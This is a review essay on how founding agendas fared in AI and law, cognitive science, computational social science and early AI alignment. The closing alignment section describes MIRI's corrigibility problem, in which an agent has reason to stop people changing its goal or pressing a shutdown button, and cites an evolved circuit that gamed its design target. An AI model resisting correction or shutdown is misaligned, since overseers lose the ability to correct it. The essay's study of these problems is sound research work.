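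Companies have since replaced all these models, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. The verdict on faithful self-explanation is "open", because nobody has a general way to confirm that a model's account of how it reached an answer is true. This matters legally in Europe, where the Court of Justice requires an explanation of the procedure actually applied to a person's data. A lender that asked a language model why it had refused an applicant could not rely on the reply alone, however clear, to meet that standard.

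## AI and law: from modelling legal reasoning to language models

Lawyers have to give reasons for their conclusions, and the founders of AI and law wanted computers to help produce those reasons. In *Some Speculation About Artificial Intelligence and Legal Reasoning* (1970), Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, and Thomas Headrick, a lawyer, proposed that their two professions study legal reasoning together and try to program parts of it. Buchanan and Headrick got most of their funding from IBM and the agency now called DARPA.

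At the time, lawyers who used computers mainly searched for documents containing particular words, so a lawyer researching child abuse might find a case about a parent company's misdeeds. Computer scientists tended to think of law as a store of correct answers. Buchanan and Headrick objected that lawyers rarely expect a clear answer and search the law for material to build an argument.

They gave the example of an old contract dispute. A customer had left the Boston Ice Company for a competitor. Boston Ice bought the competitor and resumed deliveries without telling the customer, who refused to pay after learning where the ice came from. The company's lawyer might argue that delivering the ice was an offer and using it was an acceptance, and look for a similar precedent, such as a case in which a new resident had to pay for piped water. The other side could reply that the water company had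 a monopoly, while this customer had deliberately chosen another supplier. The company's lawyer might then try a different rule, under which a business can transfer its contracts to a buyer, and go back to the client for more facts.

Buchanan and Headrick identified four kinds of thinking in such work, and these became the field's predicted problems:

- *Pursuing a goal*: linking facts to rules, and rules to consequences, until they lead to the result the client wants.
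- *Recognising facts*: deciding which events matter and how to describe them in legal terms.
- *Resolving conflicts* between rules that apply to the same facts.
- *Finding analogies*, such as the one between water and ice.

In 1970, the programs most relevant to legal reasoning dealt with other subjects. DENDRAL, which Buchanan had helped to write, proposed and tested chemical structures that could explain a laboratory measurement. Another program solved geometric analogies from intelligence tests. No program could recognise and reinterpret statements of fact, and there was little research on conflicts between rules. Buchanan and Headrick thought that nobody could build an intelligent system for lawyers unless lawyers could explain their own methods. They hoped the attempt would teach lawyers something about their own reasoning, even if it produced no useful program.

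Their forecasts about society are harder to score because they listed many possibilities along with their opposites. The system might fail from neglect or transform legal practice. It might bring good legal service to many more people, or only to the wealthy. They admitted that choosing among these outcomes could only be a matter of "prejudice, hope, fear, and the like".

A research community took much longer to form. Bench-Capon, Araszkiewicz and colleagues (2012), in *A history of AI and Law in 50 papers*, date its birth to the first International Conference on AI and Law (ICAIL), held in Boston in May 1987. A panel there presented two methods as rivals, one starting from the rules in statutes and the other from past cases. The field's main journal followed in 1992.

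### A statute as a program

The best-known work on rules is *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986). The team chose the 1981 Act because it was largely self-contained and consisted mostly of definitions. When they began in 1983, the Act was also too new for court decisions to have complicated its meaning.

Clause 1(1) gives citizenship to some people born in the United Kingdom. In Prolog, a language whose programs consist of logical rules, it becomes roughly this: a person acquires citizenship on date *d* if

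1. the person was born in the United Kingdom,
2. the date of birth was *d*,
3. *d* is no earlier than 1 January 1983, when the Act took effect, and
4. on *d*, the person's father or mother was a British citizen or had settled in the United Kingdom.

Prolog works backwards from the conclusion. To find out whether Peter was a citizen on 16 January 1984, the program looks for a rule with that conclusion and tries to establish each of its conditions from other rules or by asking the user. Suppose the user answers that Peter was born in the United Kingdom on 3 May 1983 and that his father is William. The program then has to establish William's status. William was a citizen under the old law on 31 December 1982 and had the right to live in Britain, so another rule made him a British citizen the next day. Peter therefore became a citizen at birth, and he remained one in 1984 if he was alive and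 had not lost his citizenship.

The user can ask how the program reached this conclusion, and the program displays the rules it applied. This explanation is faithful because the program derived its conclusion from those rules, whereas a language model's account of its own reasoning may not be faithful.

Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages into about 500 rules in two months, without expert legal help. Many of the rules had to change to account for later clauses. Under the Act, for example, a man was the father only of his legitimate children, but a child could become legitimate when the parents married, so every rule that mentioned a parent needed a date.

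The clause on abandoned babies caused a more serious problem. It presumes that a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom was born there to a qualifying parent, unless someone shows otherwise. Prolog treats a statement as false if it can't prove it. This works well for exceptions, which usually don't apply if nobody can show that they do. But if a baby's parents are unknown, Prolog can't prove that either qualifies, so it would conclude that neither does and deny citizenship to the babies the clause was meant to protect. Sergot and colleagues solved this by requiring the program to identify both parents and establish that neither qualified before rejecting the presumption.

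Better logic could not settle what the Act means by a "reasonable excuse" or "sufficient knowledge of English". Legal philosophers say such terms have open texture, meaning that their application to new cases is not settled in advance. In a famous example by H. L. A. Hart, a rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers cars, but less clearly covers roller skates. Words that seem plain can have the same problem. The Act doesn't say how old a "newborn" can be, for example. Open texture also complicates proposals to use law to align AI systems.

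The program dealt with vague conditions by assuming they were met and stating the assumption in its answer, as in "Peter is a citizen if he is of good character". This was transparent, but it left the user to resolve the part of the question most likely to need a lawyer. Sergot and colleagues stressed that they had only tried to apply rules mechanically to individual cases and had not addressed the much harder problem of simulating legal reasoning.

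One way to apply an open-textured term is to look at what courts have already decided. Anne Gardner, a computer scientist and lawyer, wrote a program that combined rules with past cases. When the program could not match a rule's terms directly, it could use the facts of past cases to support or oppose the rule, as Arcidiacono explains in a review that shares the title of Gardner's 1987 book, *An Artificial Intelligence Approach to Legal Reasoning*.

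### Arguing from precedents

HYPO, which Kevin Ashley developed with Edwina Rissland at the University of Massachusetts, was built around past cases. It dealt with American trade-secret law, which protects valuable information that a company has tried to keep secret. In *HYPO'S Legacy*, Bench-Capon considers it the most influential project in AI and law.

The program compared cases along 13 "dimensions", features that can strengthen one side's case. One dimension was the number of outsiders to whom the company had disclosed its secret, since each disclosure weakens the claim of secrecy. *Compare and Contrast* (Ashley and Rissland, 1987) gave an example based on a real dispute, in which Crown Industries, which made hydraulic power packs for automatic doors, accused a competitor, Kawneer, of stealing its design.

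| | Crown's dispute | *Midland-Ross* | *Data General* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders who learned the secret (helps the defendant) | 5 or 7; the paper gives both figures | 100 | 6,000 |
| Outsiders promised confidentiality (helps the company) | No | No | Yes |
| Winner | To be argued | Defendant | Company with the secret |

HYPO produced an argument in three steps:

1. Kawneer cites *Midland-Ross*, in which a company that had disclosed its secrets to outsiders lost.
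2. Crown *distinguishes* that precedent, which means pointing to a difference that matters: Midland-Ross told 100 outsiders and Crown only a few. Crown also offers *Data General* as a counterexample, because that company told 6,000 outsiders and still won.
3. Kawneer distinguishes *Data General*, because the outsiders in that case had promised to keep the secret.

The program could also vary the facts. If Crown's customers had promised confidentiality, *Data General* would become the closest precedent and Crown would have the stronger argument. A lawyer could use such a result to decide which fact to investigate, or to advise a client to get signed agreements next time.

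To find the closest precedent, HYPO ranked one case above another only if it shared with the dispute every dimension that the other did, and at least one more. A precedent with three dimensions in common therefore did not outrank one with two unless those two were among the three. This let the program rank cases without anyone deciding how much weight to give each dimension. A statistical method would have needed hundreds or thousands of cases, according to Bench-Capon, and HYPO had 33.

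The court in the real dispute also relied on *Midland-Ross*. This is encouraging, but one match shows little about how well HYPO chose precedents in general. Ashley and Rissland did not design HYPO to predict who would win.

People also had to read every case and record its features by hand, so they had already done some of the hardest reasoning. Bench-Capon describes a line of precedents in which judges treated a scaffold, a lift, a bottle of fizzy water and a coffee urn as similar to a car because all of them had a hidden danger. A program like HYPO could find that analogy only if someone had already defined hidden danger as a dimension. Sunstein (2001), in *Of Artificial Intelligence and Legal Reasoning*, similarly argued that the AI of the time could match simple elements of cases but could not identify the principle that linked them. He thought that AI might overcome this limit in the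 near future.

### Rules that can lose

Other critics object that law is more than a set of rules. *Computational Law and Epistemic Trespassing* (Lawsky, 2023) quotes the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, who wrote that law is not "a bag of independent rules". On this view, it also matters who made a rule, who had a say in it and how they justified it.

Even the literal meaning of a rule can be hard for outsiders to work out. Lawsky describes a philosophy blog that discussed a short section of the American tax code and a proposed amendment. The section contained no obviously difficult words, but the blogger misread both texts and had to correct the post several times. The readers who commented did no better, although one tried to use formal logic. Lawsky recommends that a programmer and a lawyer sit at the same screen and write the code together.

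Many researchers in AI and law had also come to think that rules alone were not enough. They increasingly treated rules and precedents as material for arguments that a better argument can defeat. In 1998 Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor showed how to express precedents as rules with an order of priority. *Data General*, for example, can be read as two conflicting rules:

- If a company disclosed its secret to outsiders, the defendant wins.
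- If the outsiders promised confidentiality, the company wins.

Both rules applied and the company won, so the second rule takes priority over the first. The company should win again in a later case with both features and nothing else of importance. If there was no promise, the second rule does not apply and the precedent doesn't help the company. If the defendant in the later case had also developed the product independently, *Data General* does not settle the case, because that court did not have to weigh independent development. The later court can decide either way, and its decision adds a new priority.

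The philosopher Douglas Walton contributed "argumentation schemes", patterns of argument that each come with a list of critical questions. One scheme is to accept what an expert says about their own field, and its critical questions include whether the person is an expert and whether other experts disagree. Araszkiewicz and colleagues, in the overviews of *Thirty Years of Artificial Intelligence and Law* (2022), call Walton's schemes a standard tool for analysing reasoning in the field.

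These models can represent good arguments on both sides, so they avoid the criticism that the field confused legal reasoning with calculating a correct result. Hildebrandt's point about how law is made still applies, because a formal model can show that a conclusion follows from certain precedents, but not that the person who reached it had the right to decide.

### How the field judged itself

In *A history of AI and Law in 50 papers*, 24 researchers wrote about papers that had meant something to them from the first 13 conferences. Bench-Capon and colleagues say one achievement of those conferences was that researchers stopped seeing rules and cases as rivals. The journal marked its thirtieth anniversary with a similar set of reviews under the shared title *Thirty Years of Artificial Intelligence and Law*. In the introduction, Bench-Capon credits the field with "considerable strides" in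 modelling how lawyers reason with cases.

The reviews also show a change of method. Governatori, Bench-Capon and colleagues discuss a first decade concerned mainly with cases, argument, dialogue and the representation of legal knowledge. Sartor, Araszkiewicz and colleagues selected nine papers from the second decade, four of which were still about reasoning with cases. For the third decade, Villata, Araszkiewicz and colleagues report a major shift from hand-written symbols to machine learning on ordinary text, which six of the eight papers they selected used. The field was therefore already moving away from its original methods before ChatGPT was released.

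The reviewers chose papers they valued, so their selections reveal little about the projects that failed. Marc Lauritsen, who reported on practical developments for the journal, was less positive than his colleagues. In 2002 he and Anja Oskamp summed up AI in legal practice as "so far, not much". Twenty years later, in the overviews by Araszkiewicz and colleagues, he still saw "not nearly enough positive impact yet on how law is practiced". He blamed this largely on lawyers' attachment to traditional ways of working.

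Bex recounts in *Transdisciplinary research as a way forward in AI & Law* that interest in legal expert systems fell in the 1990s. Putting all the relevant knowledge into a program took too much time, and the programs could not handle ambiguous language. Researchers also seldom tested whether their tools worked for users. A 2015 review of the journal's application articles found that only 7% had tested usability. By Bex's informal count, at least 30% of such articles in 2023 involved users or experts in the evaluation.

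### Where rules went to work

Programs with explicit legal rules succeeded in areas where the law is fairly simple and stable. Bex notes that they are now commonplace and that organisations use them for everything from basic personnel policies to tax law. One of the best-known products began as Softlaw, an Australian system whose developers presented papers at ICAIL in the early 1990s. It became Ruleburst and then Oracle Policy Automation, which public agencies have used to work out who qualifies for benefits. The journal never published an article about it. Lauritsen thinks academics lose interest in systems once they are commercial, so the field's reviews probably understate how widely its work is used.

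In 2018 the Dutch police introduced a system that combines rules with language processing to handle reports of online trade fraud, and they were still using it in 2023. They receive more than 60,000 such reports a year, but some come from people who were simply sent the wrong product. The system extracts basic facts from a person's written account and applies rules taken from the criminal code and police policy. It recommends filing an official report only if the facts may amount to fraud.

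Automation can also apply the wrong rule to many people. From 2015, Australia's "Robodebt" scheme spread people's annual income evenly over the year to identify those who had been overpaid benefits. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, averaging gave them an income of A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including those in which they earned nothing. The government demanded money from more than 400,000 people before conceding in 2019 that the averages were not a lawful basis for a debt.

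### What language models changed

At the field's first conference, in 1987, Richard Belew proposed using neural networks to search legal documents and argued that they suited open-textured concepts. The networks of the time lacked the data and computing power to do much of what Buchanan and Headrick had wanted. Language models have both, and they learn from vast amounts of text, including statutes and judgments, so nobody has to write out rules or record the features of each case.

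GPT-4 passed the American bar exam in 2023. OpenAI put its score in the top 10% of test-takers, although a later reanalysis ranked it considerably lower. Bex noted that year that language models were still poor at applying statutes, which the 1986 program did reliably. Models then improved quickly. In October 2025 Vals AI, a company that tests models, compared four AI products with lawyers on about 200 questions of American law. The products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers 69%.

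Exam questions are tidier than a lawyer's work, so a 2025 experiment by Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues is more informative. They gave 127 law students six realistic assignments, some to complete with AI and some without. The students worked faster with AI and did better work on most of the assignments. They included more invented material when they used a general model, but not when they used a tool that first searched a legal database.

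Lawyers have adopted generative AI quickly. In a 2025 survey by Thomson Reuters, which sells legal AI tools, 26% of legal organisations reported using it, up from 14% a year earlier. Some courts have also used it, sometimes unintentionally. Two American federal judges withdrew rulings that contained serious errors, and in October 2025 they acknowledged that their staff had used AI to help draft them.

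Even specialised legal research tools made many mistakes. In 2024 Varun Magesh and colleagues put more than 200 questions to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. These tools search a legal database before they answer, a method that companies had advertised as preventing invented citations. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. The rate was about 17% for the LexisNexis tool and 33% for Thomson Reuters' Westlaw tool, compared with 43% for GPT-4 on its own. In one answer, the LexisNexis tool relied on a well-known abortion ruling that the Supreme Court had overturned.

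Invented citations have also become a regular problem in court. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited fictitious cases from ChatGPT. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about such material. It passed 500 cases in the autumn of 2025 and was growing by several a day. Many involved people without a lawyer, but large firms have made the same mistake. In May 2025 a court-appointed official in California ordered two firms to pay about $31,000 over a brief in which about nine of the 27 citations were wrong. He had found the argument persuasive until he looked up the cases and found that some did not exist.

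These tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do much better. The count of court cases covers only failures, not filings that used AI without trouble, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate. The count may also rise simply because more people use AI.

### The problems of 1970 today

Language models can draft a legal argument although nobody has written down the methods lawyers use. Buchanan and Headrick were therefore wrong that lawyers would have to explain those methods before anyone could build an intelligent system.

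| Problem | Verdict as of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pursuing a client's goal | Overtaken by another method: language models build arguments towards a requested result |
| Recognising facts | Overtaken by another method: language models read ordinary accounts of events |
| Resolving conflicts between rules | Solved in a narrower form, for cases whose features people have recorded and whose conflict a precedent has settled |
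| Finding analogies | Solved in a narrower form by HYPO, then overtaken by another method |
| Understanding how lawyers reason | Open |

The last problem is still open because the founders wanted to explain how lawyers think as well as build a useful machine. Their explanation came from introspection and discussions with colleagues. Formal models have since made the structure of legal argument much clearer, but few researchers have tested whether lawyers think that way. Language models don't settle the question, since they can produce a lawyer's conclusions without reasoning like one.

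Three other problems remain despite the change of method. Arguments still need *checking*. Software can confirm that a cited case exists, but someone has to read the case to decide whether it supports the argument. Mathematicians can have a computer check every step of a proof. Most legal arguments can't be checked this way because the dispute is often about what a term covers, a problem known as open texture.

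An argument also needs *authority*, because a legal statement counts only if it rests on a source that is binding and still in force. Fluent writing and accurate calculation cannot supply authority, as the overturned abortion ruling and Robodebt show.

The justification a language model gives for an answer may not be the reasoning that produced it. This matters less when an advocate uses the model, because a judge can assess the argument on its merits, regardless of where it came from. But when a court or public agency uses the model to decide a case, people are entitled to the actual reasons for the decision.

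Older work on argument may help with all three. Bex describes hybrid systems, such as those at the Dutch police, that use machine learning to extract facts or arguments from text and explicit rules to reason about them. People can then inspect and challenge the rules. Other researchers use the older models of legal argument to test language models. In 2025 Ashley, who had created HYPO almost forty years earlier, and three colleagues asked eight language models to write HYPO's three-step arguments from lists of factors. The models rarely invented a factor, but they often left out relevant ones. When the cases had no factors in common, the models should have declined to argue from them, but most wrote an argument anyway.

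## Are these four fields typical? Cognitive science, computational social science and the life cycle of fields

Security economics, fairness in machine learning, explainable AI, and AI and law all survived, so they may have done better than announced fields generally do. Cognitive science and computational social science make good comparisons because their own researchers have published blunt assessments of where the fields fell short.

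### Cognitive science

In the 1950s some psychologists, linguists and computer scientists began to treat thinking as a form of computation. According to the overview *Cognitive science*, many commentators trace the field to 11 September 1956, the second day of a symposium at MIT. Over the next twenty years or so the field gained research centres, conferences, journals and substantial funding from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation.

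In 1978 a committee reported to the foundation's advisers on the state of cognitive science. It said that a "common research objective" (quoted in Gentner, 2019, *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic*) had brought the field into existence, which was to discover what the mind can represent and compute, and how the brain does it. The committee named six disciplines that would work on this: psychology, artificial intelligence, neuroscience, linguistics, philosophy and anthropology.

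Four decades later, Núñez, Allen and colleagues used four measures to test whether the six disciplines had become one science (*What happened to cognitive science?*, 2019). They believed the founders had wanted a cohesive subject, complementary methods and integrated theories.

| Measure | Finding |
|---|---|
| Departments of authors in the journal *Cognitive Science* since 2000 (1,020 articles) | More than half psychology; computer science 8.5%, neuroscience 7%, philosophy 3%, anthropology 1% |
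| Journals linked to it by citations in 2000, 2007 and 2014 | Their number fell by 23%; computer science journals dropped out, and philosophy and anthropology were missing throughout |
| Doctoral training of cognitive science faculty | Nobody had a background in anthropology |
| Curricula of degree programmes | Little agreement on what students should learn, and no compulsory course in anthropology |

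Núñez and his colleagues concluded that psychology had largely absorbed cognitive science. In their terms, the field had stayed multidisciplinary, with each discipline contributing from within its own borders, and the disciplines had never merged into an interdisciplinary whole.

Eleven commentaries followed, and some criticised the measures. *Psychology is – and should be – central to cognitive science* (Coltheart, 2023) later made the same kind of objection, that an author's department does not show which disciplines a paper draws on. It discusses a classic study of how people process sentences, written by a philosopher, a psychologist and a linguist. The study used linguistics and psychology but no philosophy, so a count of departments would include one discipline too many. Citation counts can instead understate a discipline's contribution. *The Value of Diversity in Cognitive Science*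 (Bender, 2019) describes an article with 51 sources, more than half of them anthropological. Only two had appeared in anthropology journals, because anthropologists often publish in books or in other fields' journals.

The imbalance is less extreme by better measures, but it remains. The journal asks authors to choose one or more fields for each paper. In an analysis that Gentner cites, the share of submissions listing psychology fell from 78.0% in 2002–2006 to 70.7% in 2015–2019. Coltheart's figures for 2021 imply about 62%. Psychology is therefore still dominant, but its share is no longer growing. The share for artificial intelligence and computer science fell much more, from 25.3% to 11.6% over the period Gentner discusses.

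Other critics thought Núñez and his colleagues had applied the wrong standard. Gentner asked two of the founders, Don Norman and Allan Collins, whether they had wanted a single integrated science. Norman replied that he had never believed there would be "a single coherent view of cognition". Collins said they had simply thought several disciplines were working on related issues and could use a shared journal. Memories are weak evidence after forty years, especially from people responding to a claim that their project failed. But the journal has had the subtitle *A multidisciplinary journal* since it began in 1977, which supports their accounts.

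Gentner also argues that a single theory would have done harm. The first cognitive scientists assumed that the mind works on symbols. In the 1980s others proposed that it works more like a network of simple connected units, and the journal published their papers despite fierce opposition. A field that had already settled on one framework might have shut them out. Goldstone (2019), in *Becoming cognitive science*, holds that a common question is enough to make the field coherent: what minds are, where they come from and how they work. *Missing the Forest for the Trees* accepts much of the evidence from Núñez and his colleagues but calls the field "alive and well" on a path its founders did not expect.

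Núñez and his colleagues stood by their assessment in their reply, *For the Sciences They Are A-Changin'*, and again stressed that the field lacks a shared curriculum and conceptual core. They have a point about education, since a field whose programmes can't agree on what to teach will struggle to train new researchers. Their case is weaker on the founders' intentions, because the 1978 committee set a common objective, and the passages its critics and defenders quote do not ask for a common theory. The verdict on that objective is "open", because nobody can fully explain what the mind computes or how the brain does it. The partnership of disciplines the committee listed has fared worse, since anthropology and philosophy are now nearly absent from the field's main journal.

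### Computational social science

Phone calls, emails and online activity leave records of how millions of people behave, far more than any survey can cover. In *Life in the Network*, Lazer, Pentland and colleagues (2009) called for a new field, computational social science, to study these records. They worried that the field might be limited to companies and government agencies, or to a few academics with private data that nobody else could check. They also warned that a single dramatic breach of privacy could lead to rules that stifled the field.

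Eleven years later, some of the same researchers reviewed the field, again in *Science* (Lazer, Pentland and colleagues, 2020). They reported thousands of papers, along with conferences and summer schools around the world. They credited the field with advances on subjects from social inequality to the spread of disease, but the obstacles foreseen in 2009 remained.

Companies held much of the best data. Researchers had done well with government records, which agencies hold in trust for the public, but a company that shares its data gives away an asset and invites scrutiny. Access therefore depended on public interfaces that a company could close at any time, on working inside the company, or on personal contacts and confidentiality agreements. Many companies had been reducing access, partly because of the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, in which a political consultancy had obtained data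 on tens of millions of Facebook users through an academic's app. The 2009 paper had warned of such incidents.

Even with generous access to companies' data, researchers would still have a problem, because companies do not collect it for science. Researchers who study how information spreads count retweets because retweets are what the platform records. If someone watches a video, they may have wanted to see it or the platform's algorithm may have put it in front of them, and the record looks the same either way.

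Universities were the other main obstacle. Social scientists and computer scientists worked in separate units with separate budgets, and promotion committees undervalued interdisciplinary work. The 2020 team recommended joint appointments, new curricula, secure shared data centres and proper ethical rules. They admitted that this would take far more money than social science usually gets, and that the field would have to justify the money by solving practical problems as well as publishing papers.

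Access to platform data has since improved in some ways and worsened in others. In 2021 Twitter gave academics free access to its full archive. In 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company, it ended free access and set prices that few research groups could afford. Reddit also restricted bulk access that year. In August 2024 Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram, and offered approved researchers a more controlled replacement.

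Europe has meanwhile made some data access a legal duty. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give researchers access to public data, and since October 2025 vetted researchers have been able to request internal data as well. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for obstructing access to public data. This right of access covers only research on risks that platforms pose to European society, such as threats to elections or public health. A sociologist who wants to study how friendships form still depends on the company's voluntary cooperation. The verdict on data access is "open", and better methods would not change it, because companies and legislators decide who gets access.

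### How fields rise and fall

Case studies can't show whether such histories are common. Singh, Barme and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, looked for a general pattern in 1.46 million papers posted up to 2018 on arXiv, a public repository used mainly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists. Authors there tag each paper with one or more of 175 fields. For each field, the team calculated its share of all papers posted each year and fitted a curve called the Gumbel distribution:

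G(*t*) = (1/β) exp(−*z* − exp(−*z*)), where *z* = (*t* − α)/β.

Here *t* is the number of years since the field's first paper, α is the year of its peak and β sets how spread out the rise and fall are. The curve climbs quickly and declines slowly, with about 37% of its area before the peak. The team divided it into five stages at the points where 2.5%, 16%, 50% and 84% of the area has passed. For a field with α = 10 and β = 5, creation would end around year 3.5, adoption around year 7, the peak stage around year 12 and early decay around year 19, followed by late decay.

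They analysed 72 fields, and the curve fitted 66 of them. The averages changed a good deal between the first stage and the last:

| | Creation | Late decay |
|---|---|---|
| Authors per paper | 2 | 4.5 |
| Fields tagged per paper | 2.36 | 2.05 |
| Fields an author published in over a career | 16.9 | 7.9 |

Early papers also combined fields that were further apart. To measure novelty, the team used a disruption index, which measures whether later researchers cite a paper instead of the work it built on. If six later papers cite only the paper, two cite both it and its sources, and two cite only its sources, the index is (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4. Disruption was highest in the creation stage and fell steadily afterwards. Citations per paper were highest in the adoption stage, before the field peaked.

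This fits the founding papers in earlier sections, most of which had one or two authors reaching outside their own discipline. *Role of Interdisciplinarity in Computer Sciences* (2017) likewise found that a growing field takes in ideas from other fields, which then begin to cite it.

Some of the pattern, however, may reflect the growth of teams across science, which *The Intertwined Rise of Collaboration Scale, Reference Diversity, and Breakthrough Potential* (2025) describes from 1970 to 2010. A field's last stage would tend to have larger teams than its first simply because it came later. The comparison that Singh's team made with randomly shuffled papers does not separate the effect of a field's stage from that of the date. "Decay" can also mislead, since it refers to a field's share of a total that doubled every six years. A field that lost half its share over twelve years would still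 publish twice as many papers as it did at the start.

The study can't be used to estimate survival rates, because it included only fields that already had their own tag on the repository, at least ten years of activity and a single clear peak, so a field that died soon after it was announced would not be in the data. *Phylomemetic Patterns in Science Evolution* (Chavalarias and Cointet, 2013) is a little more useful here. It reconstructed fields automatically from publication databases, without relying on official labels, and found that how densely a field's concepts are connected correlates with its short-term survival. But clusters of related terms appear and vanish without anybody announcing them, so the paper doesn't give a survival rate for announced fields either.

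### Why scientific movements succeed

Sociologists have approached the question through the people involved. Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, studied collective efforts to pursue a research programme against resistance from other scholars. They proposed four conditions that make such a movement more likely to emerge or succeed:

- *Complaint*: high-status researchers are unhappy with the main tendencies in their field.
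- *Resources*: the movement can get funding, jobs and prestige.
- *Recruitment*: members have places to meet potential recruits, such as laboratories, conferences and university departments.
- *Framing*: members present their ideas in ways that speak to the concerns of people already in the field.

Cognitive science had all four. Leading scholars such as Noam Chomsky and Jerome Bruner rejected behaviourism, which had discouraged psychologists from theorising about mental processes. The Sloan Foundation provided money, Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies brought young psychologists together with senior critics of behaviourism, and comparing minds to computers gave several disciplines a common language.

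None of the four conditions requires a movement to solve the problems it announced, partly because Frickel and Gross define success as gaining followers, prestige and some institutional stability. A field can have all of these while its main questions stay open. Results still matter, since they can attract money and recruits. But Frickel told Muehlhauser in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (2014) that new ideas are "necessary but insufficient", and that the winning ones have champions who organise support for them. The test-fairness researchers of the 1960s and 1970s proved that their main criteria conflict, and that result still holds, but their movement faded.

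Frickel and Gross drew their conditions from case studies and deliberately included movements that failed, so their account is less prone to survivor bias than a history of famous fields. But the conditions are loose enough that a historian could find some version of them in almost any field that lasted. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) objects to calling the conditions a "general theory" because they list favourable circumstances without showing in detail how particular institutions and networks produced particular changes.

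### Is there a base rate?

The evidence is not enough to estimate what share of announced fields survive. To do that, someone would have to list every field that researchers announced in, say, 1990, including those that ended after one workshop, and follow them all for decades. Frickel wanted to do something similar for scientific movements, but in 2014 he was still looking for a way to identify them systematically across disciplines. Cognitive science and computational social science don't help with the estimate, because they also survived and are at least as famous as the other four fields. They only add two more cases in which a field lasted while its main problems stayed open.

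A field can disappear because it finished its work, or because a neighbouring discipline adopted its results and stopped using its name. A count of surviving conferences would miss those successes, so the survivors' record may not be an upper limit on what fields achieve. Forgotten fields that ran out of money or members probably did achieve less than the survivors.

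## The alignment agendas of 2014 and 2016, problem by problem

In December 2014, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit, published a list of mathematical problems it wanted solved before anyone built an AI more capable than humans. Eighteen months later, researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and UC Berkeley published five problems that others could start testing on existing machine-learning systems. Both are founding papers of alignment, and enough time has passed to assess their record.

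The 2014 and 2016 agendas both cite an experiment from 2002. An evolutionary algorithm meant to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, instead produced a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. The MIRI researchers concluded that testing could never be enough without a theory of why a system works. The 2016 team saw the result as an example of a common kind of failure that engineers could reproduce and study.

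### MIRI's six topics

MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced the agenda under the title *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. In the retitled version, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) compared their aim to Claude Shannon's work on chess. In 1950 Shannon described perfect play as a search through the tree of all possible moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers know from his description what a practical chess program has to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar foundation for intelligent agents, and chose six research topics.

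*World models.* In Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory, an agent receives one bit at a time from an outside environment. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about that environment and gives simpler programs more weight. But a real AI runs on hardware inside the world it is predicting, and nobody had a version of the theory for that case. Goals raise a related problem. Suppose designers want an agent to produce as much diamond as possible, and they define diamond as an arrangement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a model of physics without atoms in the old sense, something has to determine what counts as diamond in the new model.

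*Decision theory.* Two copies of one program must each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets $3 and the other gets nothing. Standard causal reasoning holds the other copy's choice fixed, so defecting seems to earn $1 more whatever the other copy does, and both copies end up with $1. But identical programs choose identically, so cooperating would have earned them $2 each. To reason this way in general, an agent needs a theory of what would happen if its program gave an output that it does not actually give. The theory would also have to cover an opponent that makes the same choice only 98% of the time.

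*Logical uncertainty.* Someone may know every part of a complicated marble machine and still not know where the marble will come out, because working it out takes too long. Ordinary probability theory can't describe this uncertainty, since it assumes that reasoners know all the consequences of what they know.

*Trusting a successor.* An AI that designs a smarter one can't check in advance everything the new system will do, so it has to trust the new system's reasoning in general. Formal logic makes that trust hard to justify. Martin Löb proved that if a logical system can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true", it can also prove P. A system that could prove this for every P could therefore prove anything, including falsehoods. So a consistent system can't prove that everything it proves is true, and it can't prove this about a successor that reasons the same way.

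*Accepting correction.* An agent with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from changing that goal. MIRI's simplest version of the problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, but does nothing to cause or prevent the press. One proposal gives the agent exactly as much utility as it would lose by shutting down. The agent then has no reason to prevent the press, but also no reason to keep the button working.

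*Specifying values.* Nobody can write down everything people want, so an AI would have to learn it from examples. If the examples label happy people as good, the simplest rule that fits the examples may also label mechanical dolls with happy faces as good. Soares and Fallenstein added that a system can understand what people intend without pursuing it.

### Logical induction

MIRI's main success was on logical uncertainty. In September 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues defined good reasoning using an imaginary market. Each day, a program sets prices between $0 and $1 for shares in logical statements. A share pays $1 if its statement is true, so its price serves as the program's probability for the statement. The traders are other programs that must run reasonably fast. A slow theorem-prover gradually settles which statements are true.

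A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. "Possible" means consistent with what the prover has proved so far. A *logical inductor* is a program whose prices no trader can exploit.

Two examples show what the criterion requires. If a statement costs 40 cents and its negation 50 cents, a trader can buy both for 90 cents and be sure of receiving $1. A market that kept making this mistake would lose without limit, so a logical inductor must eventually stop making it. The second example is an endless series of true statements, each taking longer to prove than the last. If their price stays at 60 cents, a trader that has spotted the pattern gains 40 cents a share, and can limit its risk by waiting for some proofs before buying again. The price must therefore approach $1 before the proofs arrive, which means that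 a logical inductor learns from patterns, as a mathematician does.

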